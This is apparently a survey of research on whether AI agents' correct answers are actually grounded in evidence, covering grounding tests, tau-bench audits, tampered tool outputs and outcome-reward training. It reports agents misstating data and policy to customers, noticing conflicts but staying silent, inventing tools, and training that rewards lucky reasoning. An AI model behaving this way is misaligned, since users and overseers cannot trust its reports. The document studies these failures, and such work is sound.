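Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two ways of reducing myopia in GPT-4.1. In the simpler one, they added a sentence after each problem saying to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning. The sentence was worded as if the model had written it.

The other is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. To make the preferred solutions, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 with the inserted sentence. To make the rejected ones, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite passages that followed a block of code to rely on the code's output and skip steps. They kept only rewrites with the same intermediate and final results, so the model could learn only from differences in the reasoning.

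| Version of GPT-4.1 | Answers right | Reference steps missing | Preferred to the untreated tool version | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6 |
| With the tool, untreated | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9 |
| With the tool and the inserted sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9 |
| With the tool, after preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3 |

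The inserted sentence lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, losing 1.9 of the 2.4 points that the tool had added. GPT-5 slightly preferred the new solutions, but they contained almost as many gaps as before.

Preference training worked better, keeping the gain in accuracy and cutting missing steps to below the level without the tool. Accuracy rose further, from 27.0% to 27.6%, but that is only six answers in 1,000 and could be chance. The training may partly have taught the model to avoid certain wording, because the instructions for the rejected solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests". The drop in missing steps is a sign that the content changed too, although GPT-5 was again the judge.

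Neither remedy improved the step score. The score was 83.3 after preference training, below the untreated tool version's 85.9. This may be because writing out more of the argument fills gaps but also adds steps that can be marked wrong. The scorer's errors could also account for some of the drop.

Training on tool use can also damage a model's ability to reason without tools. When Cheng and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model only on solutions that used code, its accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Without an interpreter, it wrote programs as text, made up their outputs and continued from them, often until it ran out of space. Adding tool-free solutions to the training data brought its accuracy back up to 49.0%.

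## How many correct answers rest on evidence the agent found?

It is harder to see that a correct answer to a factual question lacks support than to see that a correct number in a maths solution lacks a proof. The agent may have derived the answer from data it retrieved, remembered it from training or guessed it, and the answer looks the same in each case. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), for example, a model answers without looking up a missing value, and its answer is right under one possible value and wrong under another.

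A careful reader can often judge from a single trajectory whether the evidence supports the answer, but not whether the agent relied on it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove this with two hypothetical agents that take the same steps and give the same answer on the original data. If someone reversed the data, only the first agent would change its answer. A scorer that sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score, because their runs are identical. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and run the agents again.

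### Changing the evidence

Zhang and Li used questions from BAISBench, a benchmark in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of each gene in individual cells. An agent gets a multiple-choice question and the data files from a published study, and writes code to analyse them. It had no web access in these tests. Of the 193 questions, 22 could be answered by computing a single statistic from the supplied data. Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the data did not support the benchmark's answer, leaving 18.

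One question is about which gene served as the marker for endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The answer is PECAM1, and the data support it, because PECAM1 stands out most in those cells. Zhang and Li made three more versions of the files:

- With the evidence intact, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the labels. The answer should stay the same.
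- With the evidence withdrawn, they deleted PECAM1, so the data could no longer settle the question.
- With the evidence reversed, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, so the data pointed to PAX7.

*Evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA) is the share of cases in which the agent gives the right answer on the original data and also responds to both the withdrawal and the reversal. Let *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>W</sub> and *x*<sub>R</sub> be its answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, *K* the reference answer, and *K′* the answer that the reversed data support. Then

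EGA = P[*x*<sub>0</sub> = *K*, and (*x*<sub>W</sub> ≠ *x*<sub>0</sub> or the agent says the withdrawn data can't decide), and *x*<sub>R</sub> = *K′*].

| Agent | Right with data | Right without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
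| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it. Their average EGA was 41%. Random variation between runs explains little of the drop, because answers on the shuffled files matched the original answers 98% of the time, as often as two runs on the same files did.

The data added only 12 points to accuracy, but more than 12% of answers may have depended on it. An agent may know the usual answer and still follow the data when the two disagree. EGA counts such an answer as grounded, even though it isn't part of the gain in accuracy.

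The combination of responses suggests how an agent reached each right answer. The last column shows the 16 runs on the PECAM1 question, all of which gave the right answer on the original data.

| Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Likely route | PECAM1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes answer or says data can't decide | Follows the data | Derived from the data | 3 |
| Keeps answer | Follows the data | Ruled out the other options | 2 |
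| Changes answer or says data can't decide | Keeps answer | Reacts to a gap but not to a contradiction | 0 |
| Keeps answer | Keeps answer | Recalled | 11 |

The EGA on this question is therefore 3/16, or 19%. Across all 18 questions, fewer than half of the correct answers fitted the first route, about a fifth fitted elimination, and a similar share fitted recall. These labels describe behaviour, and the model's internal reasoning may have been different.

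Agents often noticed that evidence was missing but didn't act on it. After the deletion, Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose it as "the only option left". The Claude agents said in 35% of withdrawal runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway.

The standard formula gives an agent credit for changing its answer after data is withdrawn, even if it switches to another unsupported option. This leniency accounts for part of Haiku's lead. If the agent must instead say that the withdrawn data can't determine the answer, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%.

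Both versions are harsh on an agent that checks the three remaining genes, finds that none fits and picks the missing one, because that agent has used the supplied data. The original test also forced agents to choose an answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never when the data were intact. The share of withdrawal runs credited with the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. When the evidence was reversed instead, the share fell less, from 30% to 21%.

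A low EGA also doesn't mean that the remaining right answers lacked support. On the original PECAM1 data, an agent could run the correct analysis, find that it favours PECAM1 and report a well-supported answer, even if it would have answered PECAM1 regardless. EGA measures whether answers depend on the evidence, so it can't be used to calculate how many right answers are unsupported.

Answers can also follow the evidence and still be wrong. In a synthetic genetics problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, the true value became −2.40 and the agent estimated −1.87. It correctly reversed the sign but scored zero both times because its estimates were outside the permitted margin.

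### Labelling each step against the evidence

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which labels the steps of search agents using only the evidence each agent had at the time, so a later search can't justify an earlier claim. Three experts annotated 190 trajectories with more than 1,800 steps in total. A judge model then applied the same scheme to 28,493 trajectories from search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

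A reasoning step counts as grounded only if a retrieved passage directly supports every factual claim in it. An agent's score is the average share of grounded reasoning steps per trajectory. The original model with worked examples in its prompt scored highest, at 27%. Search-R1, a version trained by reinforcement learning to search, scored only 8%, although its answers were better: its F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 39.3, compared with 36.0 for the prompted model.

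The labelling rule exaggerates the contrast between better answers and a worse process. It counts a step as ungrounded if it contains only a plan, such as deciding to search for a film's director next. When Search-R1 was combining information it had found, 63% of its steps were grounded. So its overall score is low partly because much of its reasoning consisted of plans and remarks about what it still needed to know.

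Shao and colleagues give an example of an agent that reached the right answer through ungrounded reasoning. The question was who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The agent's first search returned a passage saying that the comedian Jack Dee won the first series in March 2001. The agent ignored this passage, wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, and searched again. It eventually answered "Jack Dee", which matched the reference answer.

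The case shows a faulty process less clearly than it seems to. The agent already had a passage naming Dee, so its answer had some support even if the intermediate steps did not use that passage. The reference answer is also doubtful, because Channel 5 did not show the programme until 2011, when Paddy Doherty won. It was therefore sensible to ask which series the question meant. The agent's procedural error was to settle on Dee without resolving that question.

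SeekBench also reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with clear and sufficient evidence, and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. The 8.4% figure is a rough proxy for *b*, the share of unsound runs that end in a right answer. It probably understates *b* in ordinary use, because Shao and colleagues removed questions that agents could answer without searching, along with some on which agents got credit for speculation.

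### Checking successes against rules

When an agent has to follow a policy, researchers can check its successful runs for violations. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or online shop. The benchmark mainly checks the outcome, such as whether the right booking is in the database. A *corrupt success* is a run that passes this check but breaks at least one of six further requirements, which Cao and colleagues call gates:

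- The agent's actions comply with the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are accurate.
- It has done what it says it has done.
- It reports retrieved data accurately.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers the customer's questions or explains why it can't.

Each gate is scored 1 or 0, and the gated score is the original success score multiplied by all six gates, so one violation turns a success into a failure.

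| Domain and model | Original success | Success with all gates passed | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The gates change the ranking too. Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi, but Kimi completed more of them properly.

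In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human colleague. The run got full marks because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 PM when the tool had returned 23:00. Kimi booked the correct flight, so this run also counted as a success.

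GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed 124 as corrupt. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the high rates, at least in the airline tasks, but the check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

Many corrupt successes don't involve missing evidence. For example, an agent can retrieve all the right facts and then ignore a customer's refusal to be transferred. The violations closest to unsupported claims are inaccurate statements about policy or data, which made up about 35% of the violations in GPT-5's corrupt airline runs, 55% in Mistral's and 65% in Kimi's. A minor misstatement also counts as much as an unauthorised refund in the scoring.

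Some runs passed by accident because of how the benchmark works. In one run, GPT-5 correctly refused to change a customer's ticket and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also ended the conversation, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. The run passed because the database had not changed, and it would have failed if GPT-5 had made the booking the customer wanted.

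A narrower check uses no judge model. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, used a program to find the first tool call in each run that the environment could not validly execute, for example because the call lacked a required identifier. They compared ReAct with an agent that also had to follow an unchecked plan. On 200 function-calling tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 61% of the time with ReAct and 94% with the plan. But the share of runs in which every call was valid fell from 69% to 47%.

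With Llama-4 Maverick, 138 of the planning agent's 148 successes (93.2%) came after an invalid call. On the same tasks, almost none of ReAct's successes did, with any of the three models tested. The planning agent succeeded more often, but its process was less tidy. This check reliably detects invalid calls, but it can't show whether an answer has support, because an agent can repair a rejected call and a valid call can retrieve information about the wrong person.

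### Asking a judge about luck

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ReAct agents a folder of older records and asked them to predict later events, such as which of four papers would get the most citations or what prize a paper would win. With tools, average accuracy rose by about 10 points on the citation questions and hardly changed on the prize questions.

They then had Gemini 3 Pro review 1,759 trajectories, of which 630 were complete and correct. Among those 630, it noted luck or guessing in 43.1%, unsupported claims in 27.3% and verification in 15.7%. Ye and colleagues describe the typical correct run as retrieving the evidence, verifying it and then committing to an answer. That is hard to reconcile with the 15.7% figure unless Gemini often didn't mention verification when it occurred.

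The luck figure is the weakest evidence here. The judge's instructions were to look for the weakest step or signs of luck, which probably made it more likely to mention them. Evidence from before the event also cannot establish which paper will be cited most, so even a well-argued forecast needs some luck to be right.

### Why the percentages differ

The studies measure different things, so their results shouldn't be averaged or ranked.

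| Study | What has to hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | A right answer changes when the evidence does | 43% of the Claude agents' right answers |
| Shao and colleagues | A retrieved passage supports every claim in a step | 27% of steps for the best agent |
| Cao and colleagues | A successful run passes all six gates | 22% to 73% of successes |
| Ye and colleagues | The judge's notes on a correct run don't mention luck | 57% of correct runs |

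Even with the same definition of support, the supported share depends on whether one counts claims or whole answers. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about past conversations, and counted an answer as fully grounded only if the source supported every checkable claim in it. For one system, the source supported 91.2% of individual claims, but only 62.2% of answers were fully grounded. Depending on the system, 55.4% to 73.6% of all answers were both correct and fully grounded. The share also depends on which runs are counted, and the grounded shares in *DeReAct* cover only attempts where a modified agent failed.

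Each design can miss the lucky run from the viaduct example, in which the agent confused the engineer with a composer of the same name. If researchers edited the composer's page to give a birthplace in another country, the agent's answer would change, so it would appear to follow the evidence. It would fail the test only if they changed the engineer's page, which it never opened. Someone labelling its steps might find "Josef Pichler" and "Austria" in the retrieved text and mark the claim as grounded. The run breaks no policy and all its tool calls are valid, so checks for those problems would not flag it. Only a judge that compared the dates would have a good reason to call the run lucky.

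None of these designs includes the same model's plain reasoning for comparison, so they can't show whether tools make unsupported answers more common.

### When prior knowledge is a legitimate source

An agent can reasonably answer from memory, just as a biologist who remembers that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells has a good reason to choose it with or without a data file. EGA does not penalise an agent for having such knowledge, but it does penalise keeping a remembered answer when the supplied data support a different one, even though keeping it can sometimes be reasonable.

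As an invented example, suppose an agent starts out 200 to 1 in favour of PECAM1 over PAX7. Suppose also that the reversed data are 50 times more likely if PAX7 is the true marker than if PECAM1 is, allowing for the chance that someone mislabelled the file. Dividing 200 by 50 leaves PECAM1 ahead by 4 to 1, so the agent should keep its answer but with much less confidence. An agent that ignores a surprising measurement can therefore give the same answer as one that weighs it against what it already knew.

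The wording of the PECAM1 question strengthens the objection. The question is which marker "was used to identify" the cells, and swapping values in a file doesn't change what the original researchers used. An agent that kept PECAM1 for this reason would answer correctly but still lose credit.

This defence doesn't cover most of the runs. Zhang and Li report that most agents that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Some reversals changed only the proportions of different cell types, which gives little reason to suspect an error. Yet agents followed these only slightly more often (67%) than reversals in general (61%). When Sonnet 5 did find a conflict, over a gene that normally marks rod cells in the eye, it concluded that the data column "looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. This may be good practice, but an agent that questions data only when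 they contradict the expected answer will rarely discover that the expected answer is wrong.

The agents were more candid in their separate reports on how well the data supported their answers. They claimed full support in only 13% of runs where they kept the old answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of runs where they followed the data. A user who reads these reports would often get a warning that the multiple-choice answer alone doesn't give.

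An agent can legitimately rely on memory for a stable, general fact if it doesn't present the fact as a finding from the data and openly addresses any evidence against it. Memory is not enough when the answer depends on the particular case, may have changed since training, or is supposed to come from the supplied data. In one τ-bench run, Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that was not in the airline's policy. Another airline's offering such a window would not make the statement true of this one.

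Relying on memory can also keep agents from using skills they have. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes and left the measurements unchanged. The Claude agents' accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with the data fell only from 94% to 91%. They also followed reversed evidence more often, in 93% of runs instead of 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could already analyse the data, but probably gave it less weight when they recognised the genes.

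## Why do agents accept results without checking them?

The agents in the gene-marker tests often kept an answer they remembered when the data contradicted it. Agents also make the opposite mistake and drop a right answer because a tool returned a wrong one. In both cases they don't check one source against the other. They may rely too much on tools, or the underlying model may reason poorly. Training may also reward right answers regardless of how the agent reached them. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies.

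### Trust in tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tampered with the results three tools returned to 14 models, changing only the content relevant to the answer.

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. In the plausible version, the results gave a real but wrong value, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. In the cruder version, they gave the answer to an unrelated question, so that the chancellor was "11".
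- **Sub-agent.** Agents summarised documents using reports from a second model. The plausible version replaced a main claim with a false one, and the other version added a false claim to the true ones.
- **Code executor.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. The plausible version multiplied or divided every number in the output by up to 2, and the cruder one by about 2 to 101. Both also reversed the sign half the time.

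The *adoption rate* is how often the agent's final answer used the false content. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions the model could answer correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption, plausible version | Adoption, other version | Override, plausible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 12.6% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 27.3% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

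The override rate is the more worrying of the two, because agents are supposed to rely on tools for things they don't know. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered search results. On 90 of the questions, even the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

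Agents rejected some implausible results. When the code contained plausible errors, they adopted 56.3% of the numbers that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They probably had a rough idea of the answer and tended to accept results close to it.

Some agents noticed a problem and still gave the false answer. In code runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted the wrong number, the models mentioned a conflict in their final reasoning in 88% and 96% of runs, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. They warned the user in 0% and 7%. The conflict label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting, but the mentions of the correct value are strong evidence that the models noticed a problem.

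Nearly every model also called the code executor more often when the executor's output was false. Repeating the calculation could not expose the error, because the executor applied the same factor every time. An agent could have found the fault by printing a known number, such as 1, and getting a different one back.

### When accepting a result is reasonable

Trusting search is usually a good policy. Six of the models averaged about 53% accuracy without search and 94% with correct search results. In the altered results, every relevant passage supported the false answer, so an agent that looked for conflicting evidence would rarely have found any.

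The same objection applies more strongly to a follow-up test in which a sub-agent reported on a long document. Agents adopted 94.7% of the false claims, but they could not read the document and got only 40% of the four-choice questions right without the report. The agents' behavior in the arithmetic test is harder to defend, since the models solved 85% of those problems without the tool.

Even there, the instructions may have contributed, because they told agents to use the executor. When Yang and colleagues put the false number in the user's message instead, six models adopted it only 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when it came from the tool. But with the number in the user's message, the models had no executor, so they may have done the arithmetic themselves. Models adopted search-result text about as often when it came from the user (77.4%) as when it came from a tool (75.4%), so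 special trust in tools can't explain why they accepted it.

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports even stronger deference in small Qwen2.5 models. The agents sorted papers into 40 subject categories with a tool that predicted each paper's category from a citation network. The largest agent, with 7 billion parameters, gave the tool's answer at least 97.6% of the time. In 83% of cases it made only one call, so it never read a separate score meant to flag unreliable predictions. Deference rose with model size, from about 60% agreement with the tool at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion.

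But deferring to the tool was often sensible. When neighbouring papers mostly shared a category, the tool was right 71% of the time and the agent alone 42%. Looking up the neighbours' categories would have been right 81% of the time, but only a different version of the agent could do that. Wang and Vemuri tried several rules for deciding when to overrule the tool, and none made a meaningful difference to overall accuracy. An agent may accept bad results partly because it can't identify which ones need checking.

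### Habits of the model

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, attribute agents' failure to check results mainly to the base model. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Four domains follow fairly fixed procedures: simulating materials, building surface models, training property predictors and operating an atomic force microscope. Another involves planning how to synthesise a molecule. The other three involve finding something hidden, namely a molecule's structure, the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit.

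The study ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two *scaffolds*, the programs that format a model's prompts and run its tool calls. One scaffold was ReAct and the other used structured tool calls. Claude then labelled the hypotheses, tests and evidence in a sample of runs and marked how they were connected.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Gathered evidence but did not use it | 68% |
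| Stated a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after evidence against it | 26% |
| Brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, Claude proposed a molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three, and Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It later attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester, even though the check had correctly revealed a problem.

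The percentages are less reliable than the examples. An appendix reports unused evidence at 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, and revision after contrary evidence at only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. The overall figures would be possible only if GPT-OSS behaved very differently from both. Unused evidence was also most common in the procedural domains, at 82%, where many results, such as confirmation that a file was saved, may need no follow-up.

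Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines whether an agent succeeds. The model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The task's domain and scope accounted for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the level of detail in the tool descriptions for 0.1%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair the reasoning.

The 1.5% figure can't show that the scaffold is irrelevant to checking, because it measures success at the task, not how often agents check their work, and the labelled sample contained only ReAct runs. Human experts, however, labelled runs from both scaffolds and counted 243 validation attempts by GPT-4o with ReAct and 399 with structured calls. These are raw counts, but they don't suggest that the scaffold is irrelevant either.

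The statistical model also uses one average effect for each scaffold, which can hide large effects on particular language models. GPT-OSS built none of the surface models correctly with ReAct and all of them with structured calls, while Claude succeeded every time with both. Formatting errors may explain much of this gap, since 41% of GPT-OSS runs contained malformed output. More importantly, the two scaffolds were simple loops that performed similarly on average, and neither had a separate component for checking, so the comparison can't show how much a reviewer or a test suite would help.

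Another experiment started agents partway through an earlier run. One or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results when agents trained property predictors. Agents improved at finding molecular structures, identifying ions and planning syntheses only when they received nearly the whole successful run. Starting agents late in a failed run cut their success rate to 12% or less in the molecule and ion tasks. This suggests that agents tend to build on earlier work without questioning it, although some failed runs may have been impossible to recover. In the ion task, for example, each experiment used up part of a limited sample.

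### What happens when training rewards only the final answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an *outcome reward* as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A common method called GRPO uses it like this:

1. The model attempts the same question several times.
2. A program gives each attempt *i* a reward *R<sub>i</sub>* of 1 or 0.
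3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage, *A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model attempts the viaduct question eight times. Two runs check the engineer's identity and answer correctly, two confuse him with the composer and still answer correctly, and four answer wrongly. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every right answer has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. Training therefore reinforces accepting the composer's page as strongly as comparing the dates. A run that follows a sound process but fails because its source was mistaken gets −1.

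The expected reward follows the earlier accuracy equation, which *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simplifies by setting *a* to 1. A model can therefore increase its reward by reasoning better or by getting lucky more often.

Lucky solutions were common in their data. Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a problem about finding a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one solution began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. The two sides would be unequal even if every coin were genuine, so the weighing shows nothing. The solution still reached the correct answer, a minimum of two weighings, and would have received full reward.

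Training that rewards every right answer equally still favours sound habits over unsound ones when sound runs are right more often. In the earlier invented example, the exploring agent was right in 90% of sound runs and 40% of unsound ones, with an average of 65%, so sound runs earned 25 points more than average and unsound runs 25 points less. This preference weakens as *b* approaches *a*, which happens when lucky answers are easy to get.

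Reliable tools can also leave an agent little opportunity to learn to check results. Suppose an agent that accepts every result is right 95% of the time on each question. In a group of eight attempts at the same question, all eight would be right about 66% of the time. Every attempt in such a group has an advantage of zero, so the group provides no training signal. Checking would help only in the remaining groups, but it would add steps to every run.

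Outcome rewards can teach checking when the answer depends on it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge solutions and rewarded only the final verdict. The models became better at finding the first wrong step, improving by 2.5 to 5.4 points on the agent runs in AgentProcessBench. These gains were smaller than in maths, where a judge usually has to check each derivation to reach the right verdict, but an agent may fail because of something it never did.

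### Adding feedback on the process

In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Agent-RRM to write a critique of an agent's run and score the run between 0 and 1. They added 0.3 times this score to the outcome reward.

For example, suppose a checked run scores 0.9 and a lucky run 0.2, and two wrong runs also score 0.9 and 0.2. The total rewards are 1.27, 1.06, 0.27 and 0.06, which give advantages of about +1.18, +0.77, −0.77 and −1.18. Training now reinforces the checked run more than the lucky one, but it still reinforces both.

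The agents were versions of Qwen3-8B. The two benchmarks in this table test web research and general tool use.

| Training | GAIA, text questions | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Example runs, then outcome reward | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| The same, with process scores | 36.9% | 45.3% |
| The same, with process scores and critiques | 43.7% | 46.2% |

In the last version, the agent also used the critique to make a second attempt during training. The results show that process feedback can improve accuracy, but Fan, Feng and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' steps became sounder. Their example runs may also have included some that reached the right answer by luck, because they filtered runs by their final answers.

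Process feedback can improve more than agents' answers. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that training a model on logic problems with outcome reward alone made it worse at inferring explanations than it was before. Giving the process 20% of the weight in the reward reversed the decline.

Rewarding the process too heavily causes other problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding each correct step can encourage a model to add unnecessary ones. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the risk of rewarding fluent but wrong reasoning, and keeps the final answer as the main reward signal.

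Ye, Yu and colleagues use process scores to choose training examples rather than adding them to the reward. They keep right answers with high step scores and drop those with low ones. Dropping the lower half removed 65.88% of the right answers with flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% if half had been dropped at random. The filter therefore helps, but it leaves about a third of these flawed solutions in the training data.

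### Reasoning training and invented tools

Training a model to reason more can make it less reliable with tools. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests they could not fulfil because they had no tool or only an irrelevant one. A model failed if it invented a tool or misused the one it had.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on normal tool tasks |
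|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason before calling tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Failures also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on grade-school maths, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause. They attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the model that reasoned first also learned the normal tasks much better, so some of the difference may come from how much training changed each model.

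Reasoning can make a model more likely to act when it should decline, such as by inventing a tool, but it apparently made the models tested by Yang and colleagues better at questioning a real tool's results. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted plausible false search results 57.7% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary version. For code output, the rates were 19.2% and 37.9%.

### Does the model matter more than its instructions?

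Yang and colleagues added one instruction to the prompts of six models to test whether unchecked acceptance comes almost entirely from the base model. If it does, the instruction should have little effect. The table shows how often the models adopted plausible false results.

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge and the task | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
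| Check conflicts with further tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The search figures overstate the improvement, because the agents did not encounter false results on quite the same questions each time. On matching questions, adoption of false results fell by only 3 to 5 points. Telling agents to compare results with what they knew also made them reject some correct ones, and accuracy with genuine search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicts did not have this effect.

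The averages obscure how much the instruction's effect varies between models. A one-sentence instruction to check conflicts reduced GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false code output from 60.4% to 31.3%, but Gemma-4-31B's rate stayed at about 20%.

Yang and colleagues had less success with other remedies. Marking search results as unreliable lowered adoption by about 4 points. Training three models to prefer responses that resisted false results lowered adoption by 1 to 5 points, though the training used only 327 pairs of examples. Rewarding correct answers, whether the search results were true or false, had no consistent benefit, as one would expect if outcome rewards are a weak way to teach checking.

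They also found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to distinguish true from false code output almost perfectly. Adjusting that activity made the models adopt the output less often, but only one of the three became clearly more accurate. A model can evidently contain the information needed to reject a result without that information affecting its answer.

Several findings suggest that the base model matters. Models using the same code executor adopted plausible errors at rates ranging from 4.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. In *The Reasoning Trap*, telling the reasoning-trained model not to use unavailable tools lowered its failure rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on normal tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. On PyMath, too, preference training filled more gaps in GPT-4.1's reasoning than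 adding a sentence to the prompt did.

But a model's scepticism seems to vary with the situation. Muse-Glimmer, which resisted nearly all the false code output, adopted 67.7% of the plausible false search results. In the gene-marker tests, adding an option to say that the data were insufficient greatly reduced the number of unsupported answers. Coding agents at a terminal nearly always run some check before they finish, so the task and its tools also matter.

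The base model probably has a large effect on which errors an agent can recognise, while the agent's instructions and tools affect whether it looks for errors and acts on those it finds. Ríos-García and colleagues reported that the scaffold had a small effect, which is compatible with this because both of their scaffolds let the model decide whether to look for errors and act on them. An optional checking tool also leaves these decisions to the model, whereas a mandatory one at least ensures that the check takes place.

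## When does a checking step repair a procedural error?

A mandatory check can still miss an error, find one that the agent then fails to fix, or lead the agent to spoil correct work. Whether it helps overall depends on five rates:

- *e* is the share of results that are wrong before the check.
- *d* is the share of wrong results that the check flags.
- *r* is the share of those flagged errors that the agent repairs.
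- *f* is the share of correct results that the check flags by mistake.
- *h* is the share of those false alarms after which the agent replaces a correct result with a wrong one.

The error rate after the check is

*e* × (1 − *d* × *r*) + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*.

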